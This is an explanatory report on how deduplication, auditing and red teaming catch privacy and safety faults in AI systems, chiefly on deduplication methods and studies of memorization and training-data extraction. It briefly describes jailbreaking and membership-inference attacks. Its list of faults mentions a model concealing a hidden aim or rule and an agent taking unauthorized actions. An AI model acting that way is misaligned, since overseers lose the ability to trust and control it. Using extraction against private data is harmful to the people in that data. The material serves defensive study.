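# Deduplication, auditing and red teaming in AI development: what each practice catches

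## What are the three practices, and what faults are they meant to catch?

AI developers use deduplication, auditing and red teaming to try to keep privacy and safety faults out of their systems or to find those already there. Deduplication means removing repeated or nearly repeated items from a model's training data before training begins. In an audit, someone examines data, a model or a developer's practices against a stated question or standard and reports a conclusion. Audits can happen at any stage of a model's life. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately search for inputs or situations in which a system fails. They work mostly on a trained model or a finished product.

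### Language models and memorization

A language model is a program that computes, for any passage of text, a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, it picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and repeats. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, software runs through a huge body of text, the training data, and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data so that it follows instructions or turns down harmful requests.

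Much of the pretraining text comes from the web, and there is too much of it for anyone to read. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024), a guide to tools and recommended practice for model developers, notes that these collections are often thinly documented and poorly understood because of their size.

Memorization is a model's storing of information about a particular training item, and it shows as an unusually high probability for that item. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

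P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model represents a nine-digit identity number with one token per digit. If it has no information about the number, it gives each correct digit a probability of about 1 in 10, and the full number about 1 in a billion. If training has raised each digit's probability to 0.9, the full number has a probability of 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Someone who enters the text that preceded the number in the training data then has a fair chance of getting the number back. Recovering a memorized item from a model, exactly or nearly, is called extraction.

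Each extra copy of a passage in the training data can further raise the probability the model gives to that passage's wording. Longpre and colleagues recommend deduplication to make a model less likely to memorize boilerplate, copyrighted text and personal information, and to make training more efficient by shrinking the dataset. In *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) told the European developers they interviewed that larger models tend to memorize unique or rare data in particular. Deduplication helps only where text is repeated, so it can't keep a model from memorizing a detail that appears once.

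Memorization is not always a fault. *A Case Study*, a set of slides by Lee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives as examples the phrase "To whom it may concern", the date of Christmas and a person's social security number. A model may have memorized all three, but only the last is a privacy problem. The slides also compare a politician's public remark about tariffs with a private person's insult about an acquaintance. The two quotations have the same form but very different consequences for the people in them. A count of memorized passages is therefore a poor measure of harm unless someone also checks what the passages contain.

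### What each practice does

A deduplication program compares the items in a dataset, for instance by web address, computed fingerprint or similarity of wording, and keeps one copy from each group that matches. Developers can also set it to match near-duplicates, which differ only in small parts. The program doesn't identify whom a text could hurt. If forty copied web pages carry the same home address, the program deletes thirty-nine of them and the model becomes less likely to repeat the address, but nobody at the company learns that the address was there. Because deduplication leaves no record of which harms it prevented, researchers have to compare models trained with and without the duplicates to estimate its effect.

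An AI audit can examine a dataset or a whole company. Longpre and colleagues use the word for developers reading through their own dataset at many stages of its making, and they blame the problems of many datasets on developers doing too little of this before release. A data audit can also measure how common a fault is. The same guide reports that 65% of dataset licences on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models, were missing or wrong. Auditing a whole company is a much larger undertaking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as third-party verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. These audits include systems that the company uses only internally and how it makes decisions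 about safety, because tests of a single model can give a false picture of the risk that the organization creates.

An internal auditor works for the developer. An external auditor comes from outside, though the developer may grant access and pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that approach has fared in other industries. External audits do not fully solve this problem, since developers usually share non-public material under one-off contracts and can influence an audit's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits into four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. They also warn that even accurate conclusions can become misleading within weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it.

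*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the 1960s, when the US military used it for the people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, while a blue team represented the United States. The term passed into computer security, and a US executive order of 2023 defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Feffer and colleagues found this definition too vague to build rules on because it does not specify which flaws a team should look for, who should be on it, what resources it should have or what should happen to its findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, either in one domain or without a set target. One familiar method is jailbreaking, in which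 the tester words a request to get round the model's safety restrictions. Because a red team can adapt its attack to the system it is testing, it can find failures that a fixed set of test questions would miss.

Audits and red teaming differ mainly in when someone decides what to test. An auditor checking whether a speech recognizer makes more errors with one accent than another chooses the accents, recordings and error measure beforehand, and gets an answer either way. A red team tries to make a system fail, follows whatever looks promising, and may find a fault nobody had thought to look for. If it finds none, that is only weak evidence that the system has none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that risks are not necessarily low because a team did not identify any, especially when the team had little access or few resources. Feffer and colleagues cite two writers on security,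 Wood and Duggan, who say that red teaming "is not an audit" and that people who mistake it for one may share less about possible weaknesses. This is presumably because they expect to be judged.

In practice, red teaming and auditing overlap. One practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming in companies and other institutions, was on a team that discussed only the keywords on a list it was given, which is closer to an audit's fixed question than to an open search. The more automated forms of red teaming also blur into safety benchmarking, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). An audit can also contain red teaming. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes government-led red teaming of AI companies as one way to assess whether they comply with security standards, and describes the existing methods for such assessments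 as underdeveloped. Extraction can serve either purpose. Lee presents it as red teaming, but an examiner who used the same attack to measure how much of its training data a model can reproduce, and compared the result with a stated limit, would be conducting a privacy audit.

An audit or red-team exercise finds faults but does not repair them. The developer still has to delete the material, retrain the model, filter its inputs or outputs, or correct a false statement, and then someone has to check that the change worked. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes "violet teaming", which combines the red team's search with the blue team's work on solutions. Feffer and colleagues ask organizers to state who is in charge of the repair and how its success will be judged. Deleting a document from a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it. Techniques for removing one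 person's data from a trained model, known as machine unlearning, exist, but several of the developers who spoke to Klymenko and colleagues thought them complex and unreliable. One said "the damage is already done" by the time a company needs them.

### Eight faults

Privacy and safety faults can sit in the data, in the model, in what a system does once it is running, or in what its developer tells the public. The following eight cover that range:

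1. Repeated text copied out. A song lyric that stood on thousands of web pages comes back word for word.
2. A personal detail that appears once. A model gives out a phone number from a single page in its training data.
3. Unlawful or private material in the dataset. Longpre and colleagues name LAION-5B, a very large collection of images with captions, as a case in which many people trained models without widespread awareness of the sensitive content in the data. Their concern is with sexual abuse material involving children and with intimate images shared without consent.
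4. Worse results for one group of people. A speech recognizer mishears speakers of one dialect more often than others.
5. Harmful help given on request. A user asks for help with a cyberattack, perhaps by way of a jailbreak, and the model supplies it.
6. Behaviour that a model conceals. A model pursues some aim or follows some hidden rule, and its answers under questioning do not reveal it.
7. An AI agent's unauthorized action. An agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running commands on a computer. The fault is a step that nobody gave it permission to take.
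8. A developer's inaccurate safety claim. A company announces a safeguard that it has not switched on, or reports the tests that went well and leaves out the others.

Some of these faults never appear in a model's output. Abuse images in a dataset are unlawful to hold and share even if no model reproduces them. A developer can also make false claims about how it tested a well-behaved model, and neither the model's weights nor its output would reveal them. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings, so an outsider who can only send the model questions will have trouble catching false safety claims.

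Concealed behaviour and unauthorized action are also easy to confuse. An agent may exceed its permissions openly, in a log that any engineer could read, while a model that hides something may not yet have done any harm. Finding unauthorized action mostly requires watching what the system does, whereas finding concealed behaviour requires a method that doesn't rely on the system's answers.

### Who recommends the practices, and who uses them

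Longpre and colleagues wrote their guide for small and mid-sized developers, and they expect large companies to follow stricter practices. The guide covers more than 250 tools and resources up to March 2024. It recommends deduplication and calls dataset auditing essential. It does not separately recommend red teaming, but includes it among the tools for evaluating a finished model, such as HarmBench, a framework that covers 18 automated red teaming methods.

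*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest expert survey of this kind for the largest models. In it, 76 specialists rated 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; and harmful bias. Between 62% and 87%, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before a model's release would be effective, and almost two-thirds put such audits among their ten preferred measures. The survey did not list deduplication or red teaming as separate items. The closest items were careful selection of training data and outside assessment of how a company runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities. Many respondents wanted the audits to include red teaming.

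These figures reflect opinions about audits under favourable conditions, because Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that the developer carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Only 76 of the 303 people they approached took part, and about six of those worked in industry, where doubts about practicality would most likely come from. On red teaming, Feffer and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Schuett and colleagues in which 98% of respondents agreed that laboratories working towards artificial general intelligence should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

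Evidence of how developers use these practices is patchier. Longpre and colleagues report that several well-known public text collections, including RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma, have been deduplicated. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) dates the company's use of outside red teams to the launch of its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and cites published accounts of their work on GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the developers of leading systems still did most of the red teaming of those systems themselves in 2024. As for audits, Brundage and colleagues found in 2026 that most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly accessible products.

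To study ordinary practice, Klymenko and colleagues interviewed 25 people between June and August 2024, nearly all in Europe, who build AI systems or integrate them into products. Asked to rank five privacy risks by urgency, the participants showed little agreement and produced 23 different rankings. Seven put memorization and leakage of data first, and six put it last. The participants knew most of the 19 protective measures the interviewers showed them, but reported very little use of anything beyond a few familiar methods such as anonymization. The list did not name deduplication, auditing or red teaming, so the study gives no rate of use for them. One participant brought up audits unprompted and complained that finance has them and AI does not. Because the sample was small and recruited through personal contacts and LinkedIn, the interviews are better evidence of how developers think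 than of how many use each measure.

A search found no study that tests all three practices on the same faults. The closest is by Feffer and colleagues, who treat red teaming as one evaluation method alongside audits and others. They use public reports to compare six red-teaming exercises on systems that include Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, but they do not test a red team and an auditor on the same fault. The evidence for what each practice can catch therefore comes from separate experiments, which use different models and different measures of success.

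## How does deduplication work, and how much copying does it prevent?

A web-sized dataset is too large for developers to find and delete repeated text by comparing every document with every other, since 360 million web pages form about 65 quadrillion pairs. Developers instead use suffix arrays to find passages repeated word for word and MinHash to find documents that are nearly the same. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) applied both methods to four English datasets and then trained models on the results. Other researchers have since reused its tools and models.

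### Exact repeats

A suffix is the part of a text from some point to its end, and a suffix array lists all the suffixes of a text in alphabetical order. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with the word "banana". Its suffixes are "banana", "anana", "nana", "ana", "na" and "a", which start at letters 1 to 6. In alphabetical order they are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", so the suffix array is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. For example, "ana" and "anana" are adjacent and both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word, starting at letters 4 and 2. A program can therefore find every repeat by reading down the list once and comparing each entry with the next.

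For a dataset, the program joins all the documents into a single sequence and sorts its suffixes. Where two neighbouring suffixes share at least their first 50 tokens, it deletes the shared passage from one of the documents and keeps the rest of that document. Matches of fewer than ten tokens are common in all four datasets, but when Lee and colleagues read through matches of 25 tokens, they found none that looked accidental, and they doubled that length for safety. Repeats shorter than 50 tokens therefore remain. If a phone number appears on a hundred pages that otherwise have nothing in common, the program leaves all hundred copies.

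Deduplication takes a modest amount of computing. On one rented machine with 96 processor cores, building the suffix array for 350 gigabytes of web text took under 12 hours, and deleting the repeats took less than another hour. Training a single model on the same text took about five and a half days on much more powerful hardware.

### Near-duplicates

Many web pages come from templates. One dataset contained two travel advertisements, one for flights from Halifax to Basel and one for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik, that used the same sentences with different cities and dates. Exact matching catches only the identical stretches between the changed words, and it misses any that are too short.

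MinHash starts by turning each document into a set of short word sequences. Lee and colleagues used sequences of five words. The similarity of two documents A and B is then the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. This measure is called the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A 500-word page has 496 five-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle of the page alters the five sequences that contain it. If two such pages differ in ten scattered words, they share 446 of the 546 distinct sequences found across both, a similarity of 0.82. With twenty scattered differences, the similarity falls to 0.66.

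Computing this for every pair would again take far too long, so the program estimates it from a much smaller summary of each document. It uses a hash function, a formula that turns each word sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same words. The program applies the function to every sequence in a document and keeps only the lowest number. Among all the distinct sequences in two documents, each is equally likely to get the lowest number. The documents' lowest numbers match if that sequence appears in both, and differ otherwise. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity, s.

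One hash function gives only a yes or a no, so the program repeats the step with thousands of different functions and sorts the resulting numbers into r groups of b numbers each. It treats two documents as a possible match if they agree on every number in at least one group. The chance that they agree on one whole group is s^b, and the chance that they fail to agree on any of the r groups is (1 − s^b)^r. That leaves

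P(possible match) = 1 − (1 − s^b)^r

Lee and colleagues set b to 20 and r to 450, which requires 9,000 hash functions. Two documents with a similarity of 0.5 then have about a 0.04% chance of becoming a possible match, which rises to 30% at 0.7 and 99.5% at 0.8. The grouping is meant to produce this steep rise, so that the program spends little time on unlike documents and misses few that are closely alike. Of the template pages above, the pair with ten differences is almost certain to become a possible match, while the pair with twenty has about a 12% chance.

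For each possible match, the program then computes the true Jaccard similarity. If that exceeds 0.8, it counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one document into the other. If that count is less than a fifth of the longer document's length, the two count as duplicates. The program then groups duplicates into clusters. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and C don't match each other.

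The settings a developer chooses here determine which copies stay in the data. Lee and colleagues also tried 40 groups instead of 450, to catch only documents with a similarity of at least 0.9. Under that setting, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 has a 37% chance of becoming a possible match, but the later checks would reject it. Two developers can therefore both truthfully say they removed near-duplicates while using quite different standards for what counts as one.

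### How much repetition the datasets held

Lee and colleagues found repetition in all four datasets, though in very different amounts:

| Dataset | Contents | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in exact repeats of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | news articles | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | single sentences from news | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | English Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

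The makers of C4 and RealNews had already tried to remove duplicates with simpler methods. C4's makers removed repeated paragraphs, but a garbled 61-word sentence about wedding decoration still appeared 61,036 times in the training data. RealNews's makers compared only the first 100 characters of each article. This check missed a duplicate article about motorcycles in Southeast Asia because one copy began with a photo caption.

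Neither exact matching nor near-duplicate matching can replace the other. In LM1B, 90% of the entries are shorter than 50 tokens, so exact matching, which requires a 50-token match, misses them even when they are identical. In C4, by contrast, 77% of the documents that the near-duplicate method removed also contained a 50-token exact match. Most of C4's near-duplicate clusters were pairs, but the largest had 250,933 members. Much of this text looked machine-made, with pages that differed only in a product name, place or date.

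### Copying by language models

To test the effect of this repetition, Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicates and one on C4 without exact repeats. Each model made about two passes over its training data, then generated 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt. The researchers counted a token as copied if it was part of a 50-token sequence that also appeared in the training data.

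After one pass through the training data, copied tokens made up 1.926% of the output from the model trained on the original data, 0.189% from the model trained without near-duplicates and 0.138% from the model trained without exact repeats. Deduplication had cut copying at least tenfold. After the second pass, the shares were 1.571%, 0.264% and 0.168%, a reduction of about six- to ninefold. Copying had increased in both models trained on deduplicated data. The advantage may have shrunk because the second pass repeated every document.

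Prompting led to more copying. When Lee and colleagues gave the model trained on the original data the first 32 tokens of a document that had duplicates, it closely matched the real continuation more than 40% of the time. The other two models copied far less, but they also copied more often from documents that had duplicates in the original data than from unique ones. Lee and colleagues inferred that stricter deduplication might be needed to remove this tendency entirely.

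Deduplication did not visibly reduce the models' quality, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that a model's predictions amount to, so lower is better. On C4 text without duplicates, all the models scored about the same. On Wikipedia text, the model trained without exact repeats scored almost three points better than the one trained on the original data, and chance variation between training runs of smaller models was about one point. The model trained on the original data did score better on test passages that had duplicates in its training data, but that advantage came from having already seen the answers in training. The same kind of overlap in LM1B improved the score of an older model, Transformer-XL, whose perplexity was 10 on test sentences with a duplicate in the training data and 24 on the rest.

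Perplexity is a narrow test, though. Lee and colleagues mention two possible harms of deduplication that they did not study. It may hurt performance on tasks that depend on memorized facts, such as answering questions without looking anything up. Deleting exact repeats may also remove the name of a source but leave the text that came from it, because credits and attributions tend to recur in the same words. Lee and colleagues also did not sort the copied passages into harmful and harmless ones, though much of what they saw looked innocuous.

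A small amount of heavily repeated text can account for most of a model's copying, which would explain why removing 7% of the tokens cut copying by 90%. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that a passage with ten copies in the training data turned up in the output about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. Over that range, the rate grows roughly with the cube of the number of copies. If the cube rule also held in between, going from ten copies to five would cut the passage's rate to one-eighth.

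Copying rose more than proportionally with repetition in every model Kandpal and colleagues tested, from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, on two datasets and with several ways of picking the next token. They leave the explanation to further study. At every level of repetition, larger models copied more, and doubling the number of passes over the data roughly tripled the copying. The models very rarely produced passages that appeared only once in the training data, and even the most repeated passages appeared less often in the output than in the training data.

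Kandpal and colleagues then compared two of the 1.5-billion-weight models from the earlier experiment, the one trained on the original C4 and the one trained without exact repeats. They drew a million samples of 256 tokens from each and counted the distinct 400-character passages that matched the training data. The first model produced 1,427,212, or 0.14% of all such passages in its training data, and the second produced 68,090, or 0.007%. This is about a twentyfold reduction, compared with roughly tenfold for the same models in the earlier test. The ratios can differ because the earlier test measured the share of output that was copied, while this one counted distinct passages, which also had to be longer.

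An attacker who has collected a model's output still has to tell the copied passages from the new ones. One way is membership inference, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data. Kandpal and colleagues tried three tests, each comparing the model's perplexity on a passage with another measure of how predictable the passage is: a second language model's perplexity on it, how far the compression program zlib can shrink it, or the same model's perplexity on it in lower-case letters. A passage that the model predicts much better than the comparison suggests probably came from the training data.

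AUC measures how well such a test separates copied passages from new ones, where 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect separation. On 25,000 copied and 25,000 new passages from each model, deduplication lowered the AUC of the compression test from 0.76 to 0.67 and that of the lower-case test from 0.86 to 0.68. The AUC of the test with a second language model fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. Kandpal and colleagues suspect that the few passages a model still copies after deduplication are unusual, which makes them easier to recognize. The comparison is imperfect because the tests were run on different passages for each model.

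A separate measurement compared passages by how often they occurred in the training data. For passages that occurred once, all three tests had an AUC close to chance. But AUC averages over all thresholds. At a threshold that falsely flagged only one new passage in a thousand, the test with a second model identified about 10% of the passages that occurred once, compared with up to 60% of those with many copies. Deduplication thus leaves an attacker far fewer copied passages to find, but does little to protect those that remain.

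Deduplication also supports differential privacy, a stronger defence that mathematically limits how much any one training record can change the trained model. Ten copies of a letter count as ten records, and Kandpal and colleagues point out that their combined influence can be large even when each one's is small. A developer who uses differential privacy therefore still needs to remove duplicates first.

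All these experiments used models that are small and old by present standards, so their figures are dated, but the direction of the effect has support from a wider range of model sizes. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models of up to 6 billion weights the opening of a training passage and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. For passages with 2 to 900 copies, each doubling in copies raised the share that the models completed by a roughly constant amount. The models also completed some passages that had only a few copies, though rarely.

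Two other findings from that work limit how widely the tenfold and twentyfold reductions apply. On a sample rich in repeats, a model ten times as large completed 19 percentage points more of the passages, so a modern model may memorize text that a 1.5-billion-weight model would not. Longer prompts also increased copying, with the largest model completing 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of the original text and 65% after 450. Both reductions come from tests without prompts, which may miss much of what a model has memorized.

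### Copying by image generators

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that internal predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced images from their training data. The company noticed this copying first and later traced it to duplicate images. To measure how often it happened, staff generated images for 50,000 prompts from the training data, ranked them by similarity to the original image for each prompt, and checked the closest matches by hand. They found a few hundred true copies, which is under 1%.

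Almost all the copied pictures were simple graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the training data. For instance, the data might include a drawing of a clock at one o'clock, the same clock at two, and so on. OpenAI decided to keep only one picture from each group of near-duplicates. To avoid comparing every pair among hundreds of millions of images, staff sorted the images into 1,024 clusters and searched for duplicates only within each cluster. In a test on a small part of the data, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs and missed those whose two images were in different clusters. Starting the sorting from a different sample of images changes the cluster boundaries, so staff searched five different clusterings and found 97% of the pairs.

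Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. Many of the deleted images differed in ways that mattered, such as the time shown on a clock, so OpenAI worried that the model would get worse. It trained two models with identical settings, one on the original data and one on the deduplicated data, and human judges slightly preferred the images from the second. OpenAI then ran the 50,000 prompts again and found no copies. It also compared each new image with the whole training set, in case the model had copied a picture from another prompt, and again found none.

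This is a rare account of a developer finding a fault, removing its cause and testing the repair. But the developer did all the testing itself, and 50,000 images is a small sample for a product of this kind. Although the test found no copies, the true rate of copying could still be about 1 in 17,000.

A larger search on another system shows how much a small one can miss. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested Stable Diffusion, a publicly available model that generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They made 500 images for each of 350,000 captions of heavily duplicated training pictures. Those 175 million images included near-copies of just 107 training pictures, most of which had at least 100 duplicates. A search with one image for each of 50,000 prompts could have missed most of those 107.

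Carlini and colleagues also tested deduplication directly and got a much smaller gain. They used CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 50,000 very small pictures, and removed 5,275 that were too similar to others. Diffusion models trained on the original collection had reproduced 1,280 different training pictures in about a million outputs. After deduplication, the number fell 23% to 986. The two numbers may not be fully comparable, because the 1,280 figure combines outputs from 16 models, each trained on a random half of the pictures, while the paper mentions only one model retrained on the deduplicated collection.

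Several differences between the experiments help to explain why the gain was twentyfold in one and 23% in another:

- **The causes of the copying.** Every copied picture that OpenAI found had near-duplicates, so deduplication removed the common cause. On CIFAR-10 the models also copied many pictures that had none, and deleting duplicates cannot help with those.
- **Passes over the data.** Lee and colleagues' language models saw each document about twice. Some of the CIFAR-10 training runs went on for up to about three million updates on at most 50,000 pictures, so every picture came round a great many times whether or not it had duplicates.
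- **The thoroughness of the search.** A million outputs from a CIFAR-10 model amount to about 20 for every training picture. OpenAI generated 50,000 images to test a model trained on hundreds of millions, and would have seen only the most frequent copying.

Carlini and colleagues expect deduplication to help much more with models trained on web-scale data, because they saw a far closer link between copying and the number of duplicates in Stable Diffusion. They recommend it as a first layer of defence but conclude that it is not enough by itself. This fits the evidence, since deduplication prevents most copying when a few heavily repeated items cause most of it, but much less when the copying comes from long training on a small dataset.

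### Datasets that keep growing

Developers still mostly use MinHash. *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists data-preparation toolkits from IBM, Hugging Face, Alibaba, Together AI and NVIDIA that all use variations of it. IBM's version uses 112 hash functions, far fewer than the 9,000 used in 2021. *FOLD* gives 0.7 as the standard similarity threshold for calling two documents near-duplicates.

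The method misses some duplicates. Bore and colleagues tested it on 3 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. About 40% of the pages in the sample were near-duplicates. Comparing the summaries of all possible pairs took five days, while IBM's toolkit took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates. The remaining 8% would have gone into the training data, along with any copies whose wording differed too much to count as near-duplicates.

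A newer difficulty is that datasets now keep growing. Common Crawl regularly publishes new collections, and developers add code and specialist material as they obtain it. They have to check each batch for duplicates within it and against everything already accepted, so with the usual method the work grows with every batch. FOLD replaces the groups of possible matches with a network that links each accepted document to similar ones. To check a new document, the program starts somewhere in the network and follows links towards more similar documents, stopping after a fixed number of steps. The time per document therefore stays about the same as the collection grows.

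The search works only if the similarity scores show which documents are closer to a match. With ordinary MinHash summaries, too many documents got the same score, and the search often went off course. When Bore and colleagues searched such a network for documents they had just put into it, it returned the right document only 4% of the time. They addressed this by turning each summary into a pattern of 4,096 bits, which breaks most of the ties. With 30 million documents, FOLD found between 94% and 97% of the near-duplicates that IBM's toolkit found, at up to eight times the speed. The toolkit itself had missed some near-duplicates.

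*PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026), from the AI company Zyphra, addresses the same problem by keeping MinHash's matching rule but changing how the program stores its records. An ordinary program holds the groups of numbers for all earlier documents in working memory. In Zyphra's test, such a program exceeded a 900-gigabyte limit after about 174 million documents. PUFFER keeps the groups on disk in sorted lists, each labeled with its source dataset, and looks up new documents there. It processed a billion documents in 1.75 hours, not counting the time to compute the summaries. Zyphra reports using it on more than 30 billion documents. The measurements are the company's own, mostly on artificial data. The FOLD code was not yet public, so Yang and colleagues could compare memory use only with a stand-in for it.

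Both evaluations report speed, memory use and matching accuracy, but not how much less a model copies after training on the cleaned data. Yang and colleagues cite experiments by Lee, Kandpal, Carlini and their colleagues for the claim that near-duplicates increase the risk of memorization. The tools now handle tens of billions of documents, but the evidence for their privacy benefit still comes from models with at most a few billion weights.

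PUFFER's labels also let a developer withdraw a whole dataset, for example after a legal complaint. Removing the dataset's entries from the records takes about two milliseconds if its list is still separate, but can take up to six minutes if the program has already merged the list with others. The withdrawal changes only the records that the program uses to screen later material. When two datasets contain the same article, the program keeps the copy that arrived first and rejects the other. If the developer then withdraws the first dataset, the rejected copy stays out until someone processes the later releases again.

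## What can a model still leak after deduplication?

After deduplication, a dataset still contains at least one copy of each text. It may also contain many duplicates that the program missed because they were too short or differed too much, and a model can memorize any of this text. Sometimes the deletions also let an outsider work out whether a particular record was in the data.

### Passages repeated with small changes

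Exact matching deletes repeated sequences of 50 or more tokens, so changing a few words can keep a passage in the data. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, use this gap to help writers who suspect that developers train on their work. A writer can hide an artificial sentence, called a copyright trap, in her work and later test whether a new model has memorized it. Earlier traps relied on up to 1,000 identical copies, which deduplication would remove, so Shilov and colleagues varied the wording from copy to copy.

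Researchers wrote 100 traps of 100 tokens each and put each trap into a different public-domain book ten times, once in its original form and nine times with some tokens replaced. They then fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on the books, in a single pass, and ran a membership inference test on the 100 original traps and 100 similar texts the model had not seen. Ten identical copies gave an AUC of 0.90. With four tokens changed in each variant the AUC was 0.87, and with 32 changed it was still 0.68. A single copy gave 0.59, roughly what the tests with variants would have given if the variants had added nothing to the model's memory of the original.

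Four well-spread changes are also enough to evade exact matching. If each quarter of a 100-token text contains one change, no variant shares more than 48 consecutive tokens with the original.

In a much extended version, which *Nature Communications* published in January 2026, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much a near-duplicate adds compared with an exact copy. They trained four small models from EleutherAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta further on data containing n near-duplicates of a text, then found the number of exact copies, ν, that would have produced the same AUC. The worth of one near-duplicate is

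ρ = ν / n

If ten near-duplicates have the effect of six exact copies, each is worth 0.6 of a copy. The figures for 100-token texts were:

| Change made to each near-duplicate | Worth in exact copies (ρ) |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| 1 random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
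| Order reversed for a tenth of all token pairs | about 0.53 |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 0.13–0.34 |

The models memorized wording far more than meaning. Replacing 15 tokens in a passage with random ones spoils its sense, but the altered passage still contributed 0.43 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, more than any of the paraphrases. The paraphrases that did contribute kept more of the original words. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

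Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens, to see how many near-duplicates survive in practice. Its makers had already removed near-duplicate documents, which cut the original data by almost half. More than 700,000 passages still occurred at least 1,000 times each, because document-level matching misses a passage that recurs in otherwise different documents. The researchers examined 100 passages with about 1,000 exact copies each. On average, each passage also had about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits, close enough for each to count as at least 0.6 of an exact copy, and more than 20,000 more distant ones.

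Also deleting exact 50-token repeats would remove many near-duplicates, but each passage would still have about 2,500 within 20 edits of it. Each of these counts for more than 0.3 of an exact copy. If their effects simply add up, a passage that has lost nearly all of its thousand exact copies still has the equivalent of at least 750. Lowering the threshold to 20 tokens would remove more near-duplicates, but also more useful text.

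These figures describe the worst cases, since Shilov and colleagues chose heavily repeated passages and did not expect a random passage to have many near-duplicates. They also searched only 5% of the dataset and scaled up the results. Their estimate of how many near-duplicates survive deduplication may be too high, because they counted one as deleted only if it overlapped with the chosen passage. A real program would also delete near-duplicates that overlapped with other text.

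The privacy risk from near-duplicates depends on which words they share. One group of near-duplicates in SlimPajama came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which use the same sentences with different names and attributes. Training on them strengthens the model's memory of the template but barely strengthens its memory of any one commune's details. A leaked letter that people repost with small edits is more worrying, because the copies repeat the private details.

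### Text that appears once or a few times

Perfect deduplication leaves one copy of each text. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-controlled evidence on how much a model retains from so few copies. The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training data included certain added texts, such as book passages, artificial biographies, chat logs and test questions. The models had 1 or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each text was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the researchers could separate the effect of repetition from the effect of some texts being easier to memorize. The added texts made up at most 0.08% of the data.

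For the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion. The risk depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole dataset, so a password that appears once is more likely to be memorized from a small dataset than from a large one. Larger models increase the risk, since the 8-billion-weight models memorized texts after fewer copies than the smaller ones.

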